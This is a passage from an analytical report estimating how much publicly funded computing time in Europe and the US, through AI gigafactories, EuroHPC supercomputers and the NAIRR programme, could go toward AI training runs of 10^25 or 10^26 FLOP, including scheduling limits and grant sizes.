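The public authorities will pay for computing time on a gigafactory in instalments over five years, starting when the site opens, but they won't own any of its computers. The EU's share can't exceed 17% of the investment in computing equipment. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) put the total from the EU and national governments at up to a third.

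The tender divides the purchased hours between two kinds of service. One is for developing and training models, and ranges from direct access to the machines to ready-made software environments. The other offers finished models and tools, mainly for public administrations and small companies. In the first contract, development and training get 60% of the hours at large sites and 50% at medium ones, though the authorities can change these shares by up to 10%. Later contracts can use a different split.

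Bidders will set the prices, so the number of hours isn't known yet. An example in the tender, which only illustrates the scoring, uses €2.50 per chip-hour for development and training and €3.50 for finished services. Taking these as prices for an H100-hour, the average at a large site is

0.6 × €2.50 + 0.4 × €3.50 = €2.90

In phase 1, the EU and the host country would together pay €400 million, which buys

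€400 million / €2.90 ≈ 138 million hours, of which 60% ≈ 83 million are for development and training

If finished services also cost €2.50, the training part would rise to 96 million hours. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes 94 million hours at the reference rate. Five years of public training time at a large site is therefore enough for roughly one run at the American threshold, or nine or ten at the European one, if nobody uses the hours for anything else.

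At a medium site, €200 million would buy about 67 million hours at these prices, half of them for training. Those training hours would be enough for three and a half runs to 10^25 FLOP in five years, or about a third of a run to 10^26. All seven sites together would provide about 380 million training hours, equivalent to four runs to 10^26, but only the large sites would come close to having enough for a whole run on their own.

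The 138 million hours are 8% of what 40,000 accelerators can supply in five years. The public can pay for a third of the equipment yet get so little of the time because the hourly price also covers electricity, buildings, staff, services, idle hours and profit.

Höttges complained about the same gap. He said that public purchases were originally supposed to fill 30% to 35% of a site, but that this figure applied only to the computing equipment and the real share would be 10% to 15% at most. At a large site in phase 1, this would mean 175 to 263 million hours, at an average price of €1.50 to €2.30 an hour. Training would get 105 to 158 million of those hours, enough for one run to 10^26 FLOP and perhaps most of a second.

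Several things could make the public's share smaller:

- The EU pays the full €200 million only if the computing equipment costs at least €1.18 billion. At the prices of the AI Factory machines, the minimum 12,500 B200s would cost €450 million to €990 million, and the EU's payment would fall to between €77 million and €168 million.
- An operator could price newer chips according to their scores in the tender, so that an hour on a Rubin chip cost 7.27 times as much as an hour on an H100. The money for 83 million H100-hours would then buy as much 16-bit training as 46 million of them.
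- The EU and the host country are separate buyers, each with its own hours. A run to 10^26 FLOP would need nearly everything that both had bought for training.

Competition between bidders could have the opposite effect. Price per unit of performance makes up a quarter of a bid's final score, and the cost of computing may fall considerably before 2028. At €1 per hour for training and €1.40 for finished services, a large site would provide more than 200 million training hours, enough for two runs to 10^26.

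Phase 2 could add as much as €1.6 billion in public money at a large site. At the example prices and with the same split, this would pay for another 330 million training hours, enough for three and a half runs to 10^26 FLOP. But the EU could reach its total limit of €1 billion per site only if the equipment cost about €5.9 billion, which is more than EuroHPC JU's minimum estimate for a whole gigafactory.

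### The promise of an undivided allocation

A project with enough hours may still be unable to use them all at once. Spread evenly over five years, the 83 million training hours equal about 1,900 accelerators running continuously. With that many, a run to 10^25 FLOP would take almost seven months, and one to 10^26 would take more than five years.

Under the tender, the operator must provide the computers needed for exceptionally heavy work, such as training large foundation models, as "a single, undivided allocation" when the public authorities require it. But it has to do so only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible", and the two sides have to agree on the arrangements. The clause doesn't specify a number of accelerators, a duration or a maximum waiting time. An operator that had promised the same chips to a commercial customer could probably refuse without breaching the clause.

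The promise is still useful for a run to 10^25 FLOP. Finishing in 90 days takes about 4,300 H100s, or 11% of a large site in phase 1. That is about 1,200 more than the roughly 3,100 that the public pays for on average across all services. The operator could lend the difference for three months and take the time back later. It has a reason to cooperate, because phase 2 payments depend partly on meeting the objectives in its contract.

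A run to 10^26 FLOP is much harder to accommodate. To finish in 90 days, it would need about 43,000 H100s, more than the site has in phase 1. Over six months, it would still need more than half of the site, and the operator would have to move or turn away most of its commercial customers. At €2.50 per H100-hour, the run would cost €234 million, which is more than the EU's phase 1 payment to a large site.

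The best opportunity for a public training project may come soon after a site opens, before customers fill it. If capacity sits empty, as Höttges worries it might, the operator could lend the idle chips without turning customers away. But this period could be short. Deutsche Telekom's smaller AI data centre in Munich opened in February 2026 and had sold out by November, according to Bernhard.

### What a commercial customer could get

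If public bodies buy 8% to 15% of a site, the operator has at least 85% left to sell. The tender expects much of this to go to anchor customers, large buyers whose long contracts help finance the site. These customers can include American cloud companies. A gigafactory may start with only a few direct customers, as long as it has a plan to serve more of Europe's companies and researchers over time.

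A company renting 80% of a large site with real H100s would need 12 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 122 days to reach 10^26 in phase 1, or 5 days and 49 days in phase 2. With the minimum number of Rubin chips, reaching 10^26 would take 219 days in phase 1 and 88 days in phase 2. The company's contract could specify the number of chips and the dates, so it wouldn't need to rely on anyone's best efforts.

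Anchor customers also have more freedom than the site's operator. They can keep control of the capacity they rent, and the tender's conditions on European sovereignty may not apply to the services they sell. But user screening applies to the whole site, and if an access agreement with a non-EU company raises security concerns, a public supervisory body must approve it.

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public money in this funding model as guaranteed demand. The money reduces the risk for private investors but doesn't give public researchers first claim on the machine. The first AI model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in a gigafactory is therefore more likely to belong to a company than to a publicly funded project.

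## How do shared scheduling and allocation limits lengthen a run?

Small grants lengthen a run more than scheduling does. Job time limits, waiting and maintenance add a few percent to the length of a large run if the project has priority, and can double it otherwise. But most public grants cover only a small fraction of 10^25 FLOP. A project with a constant 2.5% share of JUPITER would need 1.8 years to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 18 years to reach 10^26.

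### From proposal to running job

A group that wants time on a public supercomputer writes a proposal. The centre checks that the software runs well on the machine, and reviewers judge the science. Approved projects get an allocation of node-hours to use within a fixed period, often a year. A node is one server. Each node on JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI has four superchips, so a node-hour on these machines is four accelerator-hours.

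Reviewing an application for computing time can take longer than the training run. IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), slides from the Czech national centre, lists a review time of four months for EuroHPC's Regular Access and six months for Extreme Scale Access, which is for the largest projects. Both have two application deadlines a year, so a team that just misses one for Extreme Scale Access can wait about a year to start. Companies applying for AI projects get an answer within about two weeks.

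A compute allocation doesn't reserve any chips. In its terms for Finland's 2026 Extreme Scale call, CSC warns that the allocation is an upper limit and that a project may not use all of it before the project ends. Applicants have to allow for queueing. CSC also expects them to use their hours at an even pace or faster, so a team can't save up its hours for the last month.

The team uses its hours by submitting jobs. Each job specifies a number of nodes and a maximum running time, and the scheduling software, usually Slurm, determines when it starts. Small jobs can use gaps that large ones can't. This can delay a training run, because busy machines have few free nodes at any moment. An example listing in CSCS's *Clariden*, the guide to the machine-learning part of Alps, shows 1,254 nodes in use and 65 idle. A job that needs 1,024 nodes can start only after the scheduler has reserved hundreds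 of nodes as other jobs finish, or stopped those jobs.

### Job limits on Alps, Isambard-AI and JUPITER

Clariden has about 1,200 nodes, or 4,800 of the 10,752 superchips in Alps. The rest belong to other clusters, although CSCS can move nodes between clusters. The run calculated earlier to take 36 days on all of Alps would therefore take 81 days on all of Clariden.

CSCS divides Clariden's nodes into overlapping queues, called partitions:

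| Partition | Nodes per job | Time limit per job | Time to 10^25 FLOP with one job at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | more than 128 | 3 days | 81 days on all 1,200 nodes |
| Preemptable | up to 128 | 24 hours | 2.1 years |
| Normal | up to 128 | 12 hours | 2.1 years |
| Low priority | up to 10 | 6 hours | 27 years |

The last column assumes the largest job each partition allows, running at the reference rate without waiting. The 128-node boundary is a rule of conduct that Slurm doesn't enforce, but CSCS restricts the high-priority partition to selected projects that need large jobs. A run to 10^25 FLOP on Alps therefore depends on the project being selected.

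The scheduler can stop a preemptable job to make room for a high-priority one. It first sends the job a signal, which well-written training software uses as a cue to save its work. If the user requested requeueing, the job returns to the queue with its old priority. Projects that use up their budgets early may still have access to the low-priority partition, which can help a student finish a few experiments but doesn't help a training run that has run out of budget.

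For Alps in general, CSCS gives 24 hours as the usual limit on a normal job, which is a sensible planning figure for JUPITER and Isambard-AI too. The limits displayed for each Isambard-AI partition are misleading because separate quality-of-service rules set the real ones. Isambard's *Job scheduling* also describes a small pool of nodes for interactive work, meant for debugging, with at most 16 GPUs for eight hours.

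Isambard-AI also won't start a job unless the project has enough credits for the full time requested, according to its guide to project budgets. The scheduler sets those credits aside and releases any unused ones when the job ends, according to Isambard's *Slurm*. A 24-hour job on 1,024 nodes therefore needs a balance of 24,576 node-hours. With 10,000 node-hours left, a job on the same number of nodes would have to be limited to less than ten hours.

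### Cutting a three-month run into jobs

No job on these machines can last three months, so a team runs a chain of jobs. Each job loads the latest checkpoint, trains until shortly before its time limit, saves a new checkpoint and exits. The checkpoint has to include the model's parameters, the internal state of the training method and the position in the data, so that the next job can continue as if training had not been interrupted. The team can submit the next job in advance and tell Slurm to hold it until the current one ends.

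Each link in the chain loses time in two ways. The new job may wait in the queue, and once it starts, its chips do nothing useful until the software and the model have loaded. If J is the time limit, s the start-up time and w the wait between jobs, the share of calendar time spent training is

A = (J − s) / (J + w)

Take the standard example of 4,096 superchips, which need 95 days to reach 10^25 FLOP without interruption, and suppose that each start takes 15 minutes:

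| Time limit per job | Jobs needed | No wait | 2-hour waits | 12-hour waits | 24-hour waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 195 | 97 days | 113 days | 194 days | 292 days |
| 24 hours | 97 | 96 days | 104 days | 144 days | 192 days |
| 3 days | 32 | 95 days | 98 days | 111 days | 127 days |

Splitting a run into a chain of jobs adds little time. Even with 12-hour jobs, loading the model 195 times adds only two days. Waiting in the queue lengthens the run much more, especially when jobs are short. If every 12-hour job waits half a day in the queue, the run takes twice as long.

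The slow starts count against the budget, though the waits don't. Each fifteen-minute start on 4,096 superchips uses 1,024 accelerator-hours, so 195 starts use about 200,000 hours, or 2% of the total.

Failures can end a job long before it reaches the official time limit. At the rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, a group of 4,096 chips would have a failure about every 12 hours. If each failure ends the job and sends the team back to the queue, a three-day limit is no better than a 12-hour one. A team can avoid this by requesting a few spare nodes and restarting inside the same job. In the logs of the Apertus 1.5 project, the larger model's 101 jobs lasted only about seven hours on average. They ran on 512 nodes, a size for which CSCS now allows three days, so something other than the time limit, possibly failures, must have ended most of them.

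Maintenance takes less time. CSCS reserves Wednesday mornings from 8 to 12 for updates, which is 2.4% of the week if it uses every window. When CSCS needs to empty the machine, the scheduler won't start a job that could run into the window. Two full three-day jobs and one 20-hour job fit between two such windows.

A priority project with three-day jobs, two-hour waits between jobs and weekly maintenance would need about 101 days instead of 95, before counting failures. The same run in 24-hour jobs with 12-hour waits would need about 148 days. The best arrangement is a reservation, in which the centre sets aside a block of nodes for one project for weeks. A centre can also give a project more nodes partway through a run, as when the Apertus team doubled its nodes on Alps.

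### What the largest grants are worth

Most EuroHPC grants are much smaller than the 9.4 million accelerator-hours needed to reach 10^25 FLOP at the reference rate. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* lists three modes for industry: Playground for beginners, Fast Lane for medium-sized projects and Large Scale for anything above 50,000 GPU-hours. Researchers and public bodies have a separate mode, AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects.

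| Type of access | Largest grant | Accelerator-hours | FLOP at 30% MFU | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | 5,000 | 5.3 × 10^21 | 0.05% |
| Fast Lane | 50,000 GPU-hours | 50,000 | 5.3 × 10^22 | 0.5% |
| AI for Science | 90,000 node-hours | 360,000 | 3.8 × 10^23 | 3.8% |
| Large Scale | 2.4 million GPU-hours | 2.4 million | 2.6 × 10^24 | 26% |
| Extreme Scale | 3 million node-hours | 12 million | 1.3 × 10^25 | 128% |

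The sizes come from IT4Innovations' slides, and the conversion assumes that every project gets nodes with four H100-class chips each. On Leonardo or LUMI, the same number of hours provides little more than a third as much compute.

**Extreme Scale Access** has a ceiling of 3 million node-hours, more than the 2.3 million JUPITER node-hours that a run to 10^25 FLOP would need, but that ceiling is for the whole programme, which also covers machines without accelerators. For JUPITER, the same slides list 527,040 node-hours on offer and a maximum of 220,000 per project. The total is exactly 1% of what 6,000 nodes can supply in a leap year, so it was presumably set as a percentage. A project that used its maximum would reach 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 9.4% of the European threshold, and all the hours on offer together would reach 23%.

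**Large Scale Access** has a higher limit on some machines. Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a copy of the official call on a grants website, gives a maximum of 4,644,864 GPU-hours per proposal on MareNostrum 5. But the call also limits the hours available each month to 339,000 and the length of a project to 12 months, so a project could use at most about 4.07 million GPU-hours, or 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same monthly limit, a run to 10^25 FLOP would take 28 months.

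Because of demand, MareNostrum 5 and the GPU part of LUMI are currently unavailable for new allocations even through this route, according to Granted's copy of the call. ADR Association (2025) reports that industrial AI projects can together use at most 30% of EuroHPC's share of access time. If EuroHPC has half of JUPITER's time, matching its half of the cost, all of Europe's companies could together use up to 3,600 of the machine's superchips. A single company using all 3,600 would need 108 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

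National programmes can offer larger allocations on special occasions, such as the opening of a new machine. Before JUPITER opened, Germany announced a competition for AI projects with about 15 million GPU-hours on it, according to AIwire (2025). That is 26 days of the whole system, enough for 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A single winner could have crossed the European threshold with all the hours, but the organisers planned to share them among several projects.

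In the UK, a project on Isambard-AI would need 2.3 million node-hours from the AI Research Resource, nearly 200 times what the average project could have had in the first year.

The US Department of Energy has two main competitions for time on its open machines, such as Frontier. INCITE distributes the larger part, and ALCC supports projects closer to the department's own priorities. Each Frontier node has four MI250Xs, so a node-hour yields about 1.65 × 10^18 FLOP at 30% MFU. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 6 million node-hours. A grant of a million node-hours, which would be large for either programme, would cover 17% of the run, or 12% at the 22% MFU Frontier reached in its largest published test. The department could provide the time for a full run, which would take about 7% of Frontier's year, but it would have to give up half a dozen large science projects.

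### Two million hours on older chips

In 2024, the EU-funded project AI-BOOST ran the Large AI Grand Challenge, an early attempt to give European start-ups enough computing time for a serious language model. According to AI-BOOST's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, each winner was offered €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI or Leonardo, to be used within 12 months. The competition drew 94 proposals, and LUMI reports that the four winners shared 8 million GPU-hours.

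Two million hours sounds like a fifth of the way to 10^25 FLOP, but the chips are slower than H100s. On LUMI's MI250Xs, at 30% of a peak of 383 teraFLOP/s, the grant is worth

2 × 10^6 × 383 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 3,600 ≈ 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP

or 8.3% of the threshold. On Leonardo's custom A100s it comes to 7.8%, or 13% if the team reaches the 50% utilization that some small models have achieved on that kind of chip. All four grants together would fall far short of 10^25 FLOP.

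EuroHPC JU added a fifth award of 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5 for the runner-up, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. MareNostrum has Hopper chips, so these hours provide 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Multiverse therefore received slightly more computation than the winners did, with less than half the hours.

### Will EUROPA reach 10^25 FLOP?

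The second competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, was much more ambitious. The Commission launched it in February 2026 to select a single project to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) encourages mixture-of-experts models. Applicants had to have already built models with more than 100 billion parameters, and the winner has to release the new model's weights and architecture, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026).

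The winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Its members include two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. The consortium plans to release a model with about 500 billion parameters in 2027, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, 2026).

The prize is "up to 2.5% of the overall EuroHPC computing capacity for one year", in the words of EuroHPC JU (2026). None of the announcements turns this into hours. But it is easy to work out how large the total would have to be. If EuroHPC's machines add up to N H100-equivalents in BF16, a year of the share provides 0.025 × N × 8,760 accelerator-hours, and this has to equal 9.4 million:

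N = 9.4 × 10^6 / (0.025 × 8,760) ≈ 43,000

At 40% MFU the requirement falls to 32,000, and at 20% it rises to 64,000.

The five largest EuroHPC machines known to be running (JUPITER, Leonardo, LUMI, MareNostrum 5 and Arrhenius) add up to about 39,700 H100-equivalents. Older and smaller systems add a few hundred, for a total of roughly 40,000, which is 7% short of the requirement. Daedalus in Greece and HammerHAI in Stuttgart would together close the gap.

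The 2.5% in EUROPA's prize may apply only to the time that EuroHPC JU can give away, in which case the award is half as large. The countries that host EuroHPC JU's machines keep a large part of the time on them. *Access to EuroHPC Systems* puts EuroHPC JU's portion at 35% to 50%, depending on the type of machine.

A third possibility is that the organisers measured capacity in 64-bit speed, as supercomputing centres usually do. IT4Innovations' slides give about 2 exaFLOP/s as EuroHPC's expected total for 2026. A 2.5% share would be 50 petaFLOP/s, the speed of about 1,200 of JUPITER's superchips.

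| What the 2.5% applies to | H100-equivalents for a year | FLOP at 20% MFU | FLOP at 30% | FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC JU's portion of running machines | 500 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| All time on running machines | 1,000 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 2 exaFLOP/s in 64-bit, taken on JUPITER | 1,200 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| All time, including machines due by 2027* | 1,300 | 8.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

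*Daedalus, HammerHAI, MeluXina-AI, Mimer and the estimated MareNostrum 5 upgrade, as if all of them ran for the whole year.

EUROPA will probably stay below 10^25 FLOP if it relies on this award alone. At 30% utilization, two interpretations of the award slightly exceed 10^25 FLOP, but every figure in the table is a maximum because the award is worded as "up to". At the 21% utilization that Reflection reported for Beam, also a mixture-of-experts model, even the most generous interpretation gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The team would also lose some hours to failures and use others for experiments.

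Building the model doesn't require 10^25 FLOP, though. A mixture of experts with 500 billion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, would use 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters in total, needed 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, less than the smallest award in the table, which is 4.4 million. A dense model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is three times the European threshold and well beyond what the prize would provide, however it is interpreted.

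Domyn could also add computing time on a large supercomputer that it is building with NVIDIA and the United Arab Emirates (Domyn, 2026). Any training of the model there would count toward the same total. Domyn's recent work is at a much smaller scale. 葉 reports that the company used Leonardo to train Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model released in October, on 13 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the threshold.

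### When a run is too long to be worth finishing

A project with a small share of a supercomputer can reach any FLOP threshold if it runs long enough, but chips and training methods keep improving in the meantime. A project that starts later with better chips and methods can finish first, or train a better model with the same number of FLOP.

The trade-off has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a team wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can choose when to start. Starting later leaves less time, but each day of training is worth more. If the value of a day grows by a factor k for every year of delay, the result of a run that lasts L years is proportional to

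L × k^(−L)

The best run length in years is L = 1 / ln k, where k is how many times more productive chips, methods and budgets together make training each year. If k is 2.7, the best length is one year; at 7.4 it is six months, and at 1.4 it is three years. If a team has locked in its hardware and method and runs for longer than the best length, it should have started later.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical maximum for a training run, though its most aggressive scenario gives six months. Epoch AI found that leading models' training runs had been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and projected that they would reach a year around 2029. It allows that runs could last longer if developers expected slower progress, or be shorter if they expected faster progress.

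A public project doesn't quite fit the calculation. Its machine stays the same until the centre replaces it, and its budget may not grow, so only better methods limit how long a run should last. If those methods made training three times as productive each year, the limit would still be 11 months.

The thresholds count only operations, so a team that waits for a better method on the same machine will reach them later, though waiting for a faster machine can save time. LUMI would need 2.3 years for 10^26 FLOP, so a run that started now and had the whole machine would end in spring 2029. LUMI-AI, due in the second half of 2027, would need 6 to 11 months, so a team that waited until January 2028 and then used all of it would finish before the end of that year.

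The next table shows how much of each machine a project would need, without any lost time, to reach 10^26 FLOP within each limit.

| Machine | Share for 10^26 in one year | Share for 10^26 in six months |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 24% | 48% |
| JUPITER | 45% | 89% |
| Equinox | 47% | 94% |
| IT4LIA | 59% | 117% |
| Alps | 99% | 199% |
| Lux | 106% | 212% |
| Isambard-AI | 196% | 392% |

A requirement above 100% cannot be met in practice. That rules out Isambard-AI and Lux under either limit, and Alps as well, since no machine runs for a year without stopping. LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and Tuolumne are even further out of reach, since each would need more than two years.

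JUPITER, Equinox and IT4LIA could each reach 10^26 FLOP within a year if their owners gave one project about half of the machine. The project would need 45% of JUPITER, or 53% if the machine were available 85% of the time. Allocating that much would be a political decision, because ordinary calls for proposals award far smaller shares. If the run had to finish within six months, only El Capitan could do it with well under the whole machine, and it is used for nuclear weapons work. The planned 100,000-accelerator sites would be fast enough under either limit, though a public project at a gigafactory would depend on the operator's willingness to lend it the chips.

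### JUPITER at four shares

The effect of sharing is easiest to see on a single machine. The first run time in each pair assumes 30% MFU and no interruptions. The second assumes that waiting, failures and maintenance take up a fifth of the total elapsed time.

| Share of JUPITER | Superchips | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 at 80% availability | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 at 80% availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
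| 100% | 24,000 | 16 days | 20 days | 163 days | 203 days |
| 40% | 9,600 | 41 days | 51 days | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 10% | 2,400 | 163 days | 203 days | 4.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 2.5% | 600 | 1.8 years | 2.2 years | 18 years | 22 years |

All but the first of these shares correspond to real grants. At its peak, Apertus had 38% of Alps. MareNostrum 5 has a monthly limit of about 10% of its accelerators, and the Frontier AI Grand Challenge's figure is 2.5%. A project with 38% of JUPITER could reach the European threshold in under two months. With 2.5% of JUPITER alone, it would have done a little over half of the work when the Grand Challenge's one-year grant ran out.

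## How far would a NAIRR allocation go?

A grant from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), the main US programme for sharing AI computers with researchers, provides only a small fraction of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The largest grant with a published size would yield about 4% of 10^25 FLOP, and a typical one less than 0.1%. Until this year, NAIRR probably gave out a total of between 1 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP a year. Horizon, a new machine in Texas, could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 39 days, but only if one project had the whole machine.

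### A programme without its own supercomputer

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's university research, leads NAIRR. The programme, which owns no supercomputer, grants researchers and teachers time on university and government machines, along with cloud time and software that companies donate.

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a blog post from Granted, which sells grant-writing software. NSF is now making the programme permanent. In September it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). The new centre's tasks include running a national portal, supporting users and coordinating the owners of the machines, according to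 *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The money can't be used to buy infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so the award adds no accelerators.

The programme's legal and financial basis is weaker than the word "permanent" suggests. As of June 2025, Congress had not fully authorized NAIRR or given it its own funding, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). NSF's overall budget is also in dispute. Congress approved $8.75 billion for 2026, but the White House has requested about $4.0 billion for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

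### The machines behind NAIRR

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the government-funded systems that were available in January. The table shows the main ones, plus Horizon. The times assume that one run uses every listed accelerator at 30% MFU without interruption.

| System | Site | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
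| Horizon | TACC, Texas | 4,000 Blackwell | 10,100 | 39 days |
| Vista | TACC, Texas | 608 GH200 | 608 | 1.8 years |
| DeltaAI | NCSA, Illinois | 456 H100-class | 456 | 2.3 years |
| Expanse AI | San Diego | 136 H100 | 136 | 7.9 years |
| Delta | NCSA, Illinois | 400 A100 | 126 | 8.5 years |
| Jetstream2 | Indiana University | 360 A100 | 114 | 9.4 years |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh | 80 H100 | 80 | 13 years |
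| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 H100 | 80 | 13 years |

Without Horizon, there are 1,360 H100-class chips, a quarter as many as Isambard-AI has. The January list also has well over 1,000 other Nvidia chips, most slower than the A100, and a few specialised AI systems from companies such as Cerebras and Intel.

Even these small machines are much more powerful than what most academics have. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. Four H100s would need 267 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

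### Horizon

Horizon is the first supercomputer of NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which TACC runs. Its 4,000 GPUs were operational by July 2026, and early users were due to get access soon afterwards, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). A second part, due this winter, has only CPUs and won't speed up training.

Stanzione (2026), in *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*, gives Horizon's BF16 speed as about 20 exaFLOP/s. That is 5 petaFLOP/s per GPU, twice the dense peak of Nvidia's GB200, so the figure must include sparsity. With the dense peak, the whole machine would train at

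4,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 3.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 3.0 exaFLOP/s

and reach 10^25 FLOP in 39 days and 10^26 in 386. Those are the same times as for Lux, which has about as many chips of about the same speed.

Getting the whole machine would be difficult. TACC's four largest existing systems are effectively always full. Users submit 477 jobs an hour, and no job can run for more than 48 hours. Stanzione reports that users complain most often about waiting time. If Horizon has the same time limit, a run to 10^25 FLOP would take at least 20 jobs. A day's wait before each job would lengthen the run from 39 days to about 58.

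The University of Texas also reserves more than 1,000 of its GPUs for its own Center for Generative AI, according to UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI*. It is unclear from the announcement how many of these, if any, are in Horizon. If 1,000 were, the other 3,000 would need 51 days.

NAIRR's share of Horizon isn't public. According to Granted, a "Deep Partnership" track gives selected teams access to thousands of GB200s. If that is right, it is the only part of NAIRR large enough to be useful for a 10^25 FLOP run. A team with 2,000 of Horizon's GPUs would need 77 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

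### What one grant is worth

Applying is fairly easy. A research proposal is at most three pages long, reviewers meet about once a month, and successful teams hear within three months. They then have a year to use their computing time and must publish their results openly.

A team could request all 9.4 million H100-hours needed to reach 10^25 FLOP, because a 2024 copy of the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit on requests. But a committee of the machines' owners matches proposals to available resources and can grant less than the team requested.

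Published grants are far smaller:

| Grant | Size | H100-hours | FLOP at 30% MFU | Grants needed for 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter grant (estimate) | 1,500 A100-hours | 470 | 5.1 × 10^20 | 20,000 |
| Small research grant, Anvil AI | 2,000 H100-hours | 2,000 | 2.1 × 10^21 | 4,700 |
| Typical research grant, Delta | 20,000 A100-hours | 6,300 | 6.7 × 10^21 | 1,500 |
| Nvidia's minimum grant | 32 GPUs for 30 days | 23,000 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 410 |
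| Hubble language models | 200,000 A100-hours | 63,000 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 150 |
| CREDIT weather models, Summit | 3 million V100-hours | 380,000 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 25 |

**The starter grant** is an estimate because NAIRR doesn't publish how many hours it gives Start-Up projects, which last up to three months. TACC's *Requesting an Allocation* lists a limit of 500 node-hours on Lonestar6 for TACC's own start-up projects. The table uses that limit and assumes three A100s per node.

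**Research grants** vary a lot in size. Florida State University received the 2,000 hours on Anvil AI to adapt and test existing language models for communication between patients and doctors, according to FSU's *School Researchers Secure National AI Infrastructure Award to Advance Patient–Clinician Communication*. That is plenty, because fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, and the grant would cover more than 40 such runs. The University of Utah reports that the 20,000 hours on Delta went to research on compressing language models. In the table, these are assumed to be A100-hours.

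**Nvidia's grants** provide at least four DGX servers for at least a month, according to Granted. A DGX server normally has eight GPUs, and the table assumes they are H100s.

**Hubble** is a set of language models for studying how models memorize their training data. *Hubble* (2025) reports that the project used its allocated hours on a cluster of 64 A100s, which comes to about 130 days. The eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training them took 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP in total, which fits the assumption of 30% utilization well.

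**CREDIT**, a project to build AI weather models, received the largest grant with a published size. Feldman, in *NSF NCAR researcher awarded large resource grant in national AI initiative*, gives it as 500,000 node-hours on Summit at Oak Ridge, or 3 million GPU-hours. The number of hours is almost a third of what a run to 10^25 FLOP needs on H100s, but Summit's V100 chips, from 2017, had a 16-bit peak of only 125 teraFLOP/s:

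3 × 10^6 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 3,600 ≈ 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Even that may be too high for weather models. At the 8% that the brain-tissue models reached on JUPITER, the grant would have yielded 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Nobody can get a grant of Summit time now, because Oak Ridge shut the machine down in November 2024.

Some grants come as cloud credits. In September 2026, an H100 cost about $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist cloud companies and $7 to $11 from the large ones, according to *AquiLLM* (2026). So $10,000 in credits buys between 900 and 5,000 H100-hours. A run to 10^25 FLOP would cost $19 million to $33 million at a specialist company and $66 million to $103 million at a large one.

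### How much NAIRR gives out in a year

NSF doesn't publish a yearly total, but there are two ways to estimate it.

One way to estimate NAIRR's total compute is to start from the grants. NAIRR supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, or 360 a year. If each received the 2,000 H100-hours of the small research grant, the total would be 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP a year. If each received 20,000 A100-hours, it would be 2.4 × 10^24.

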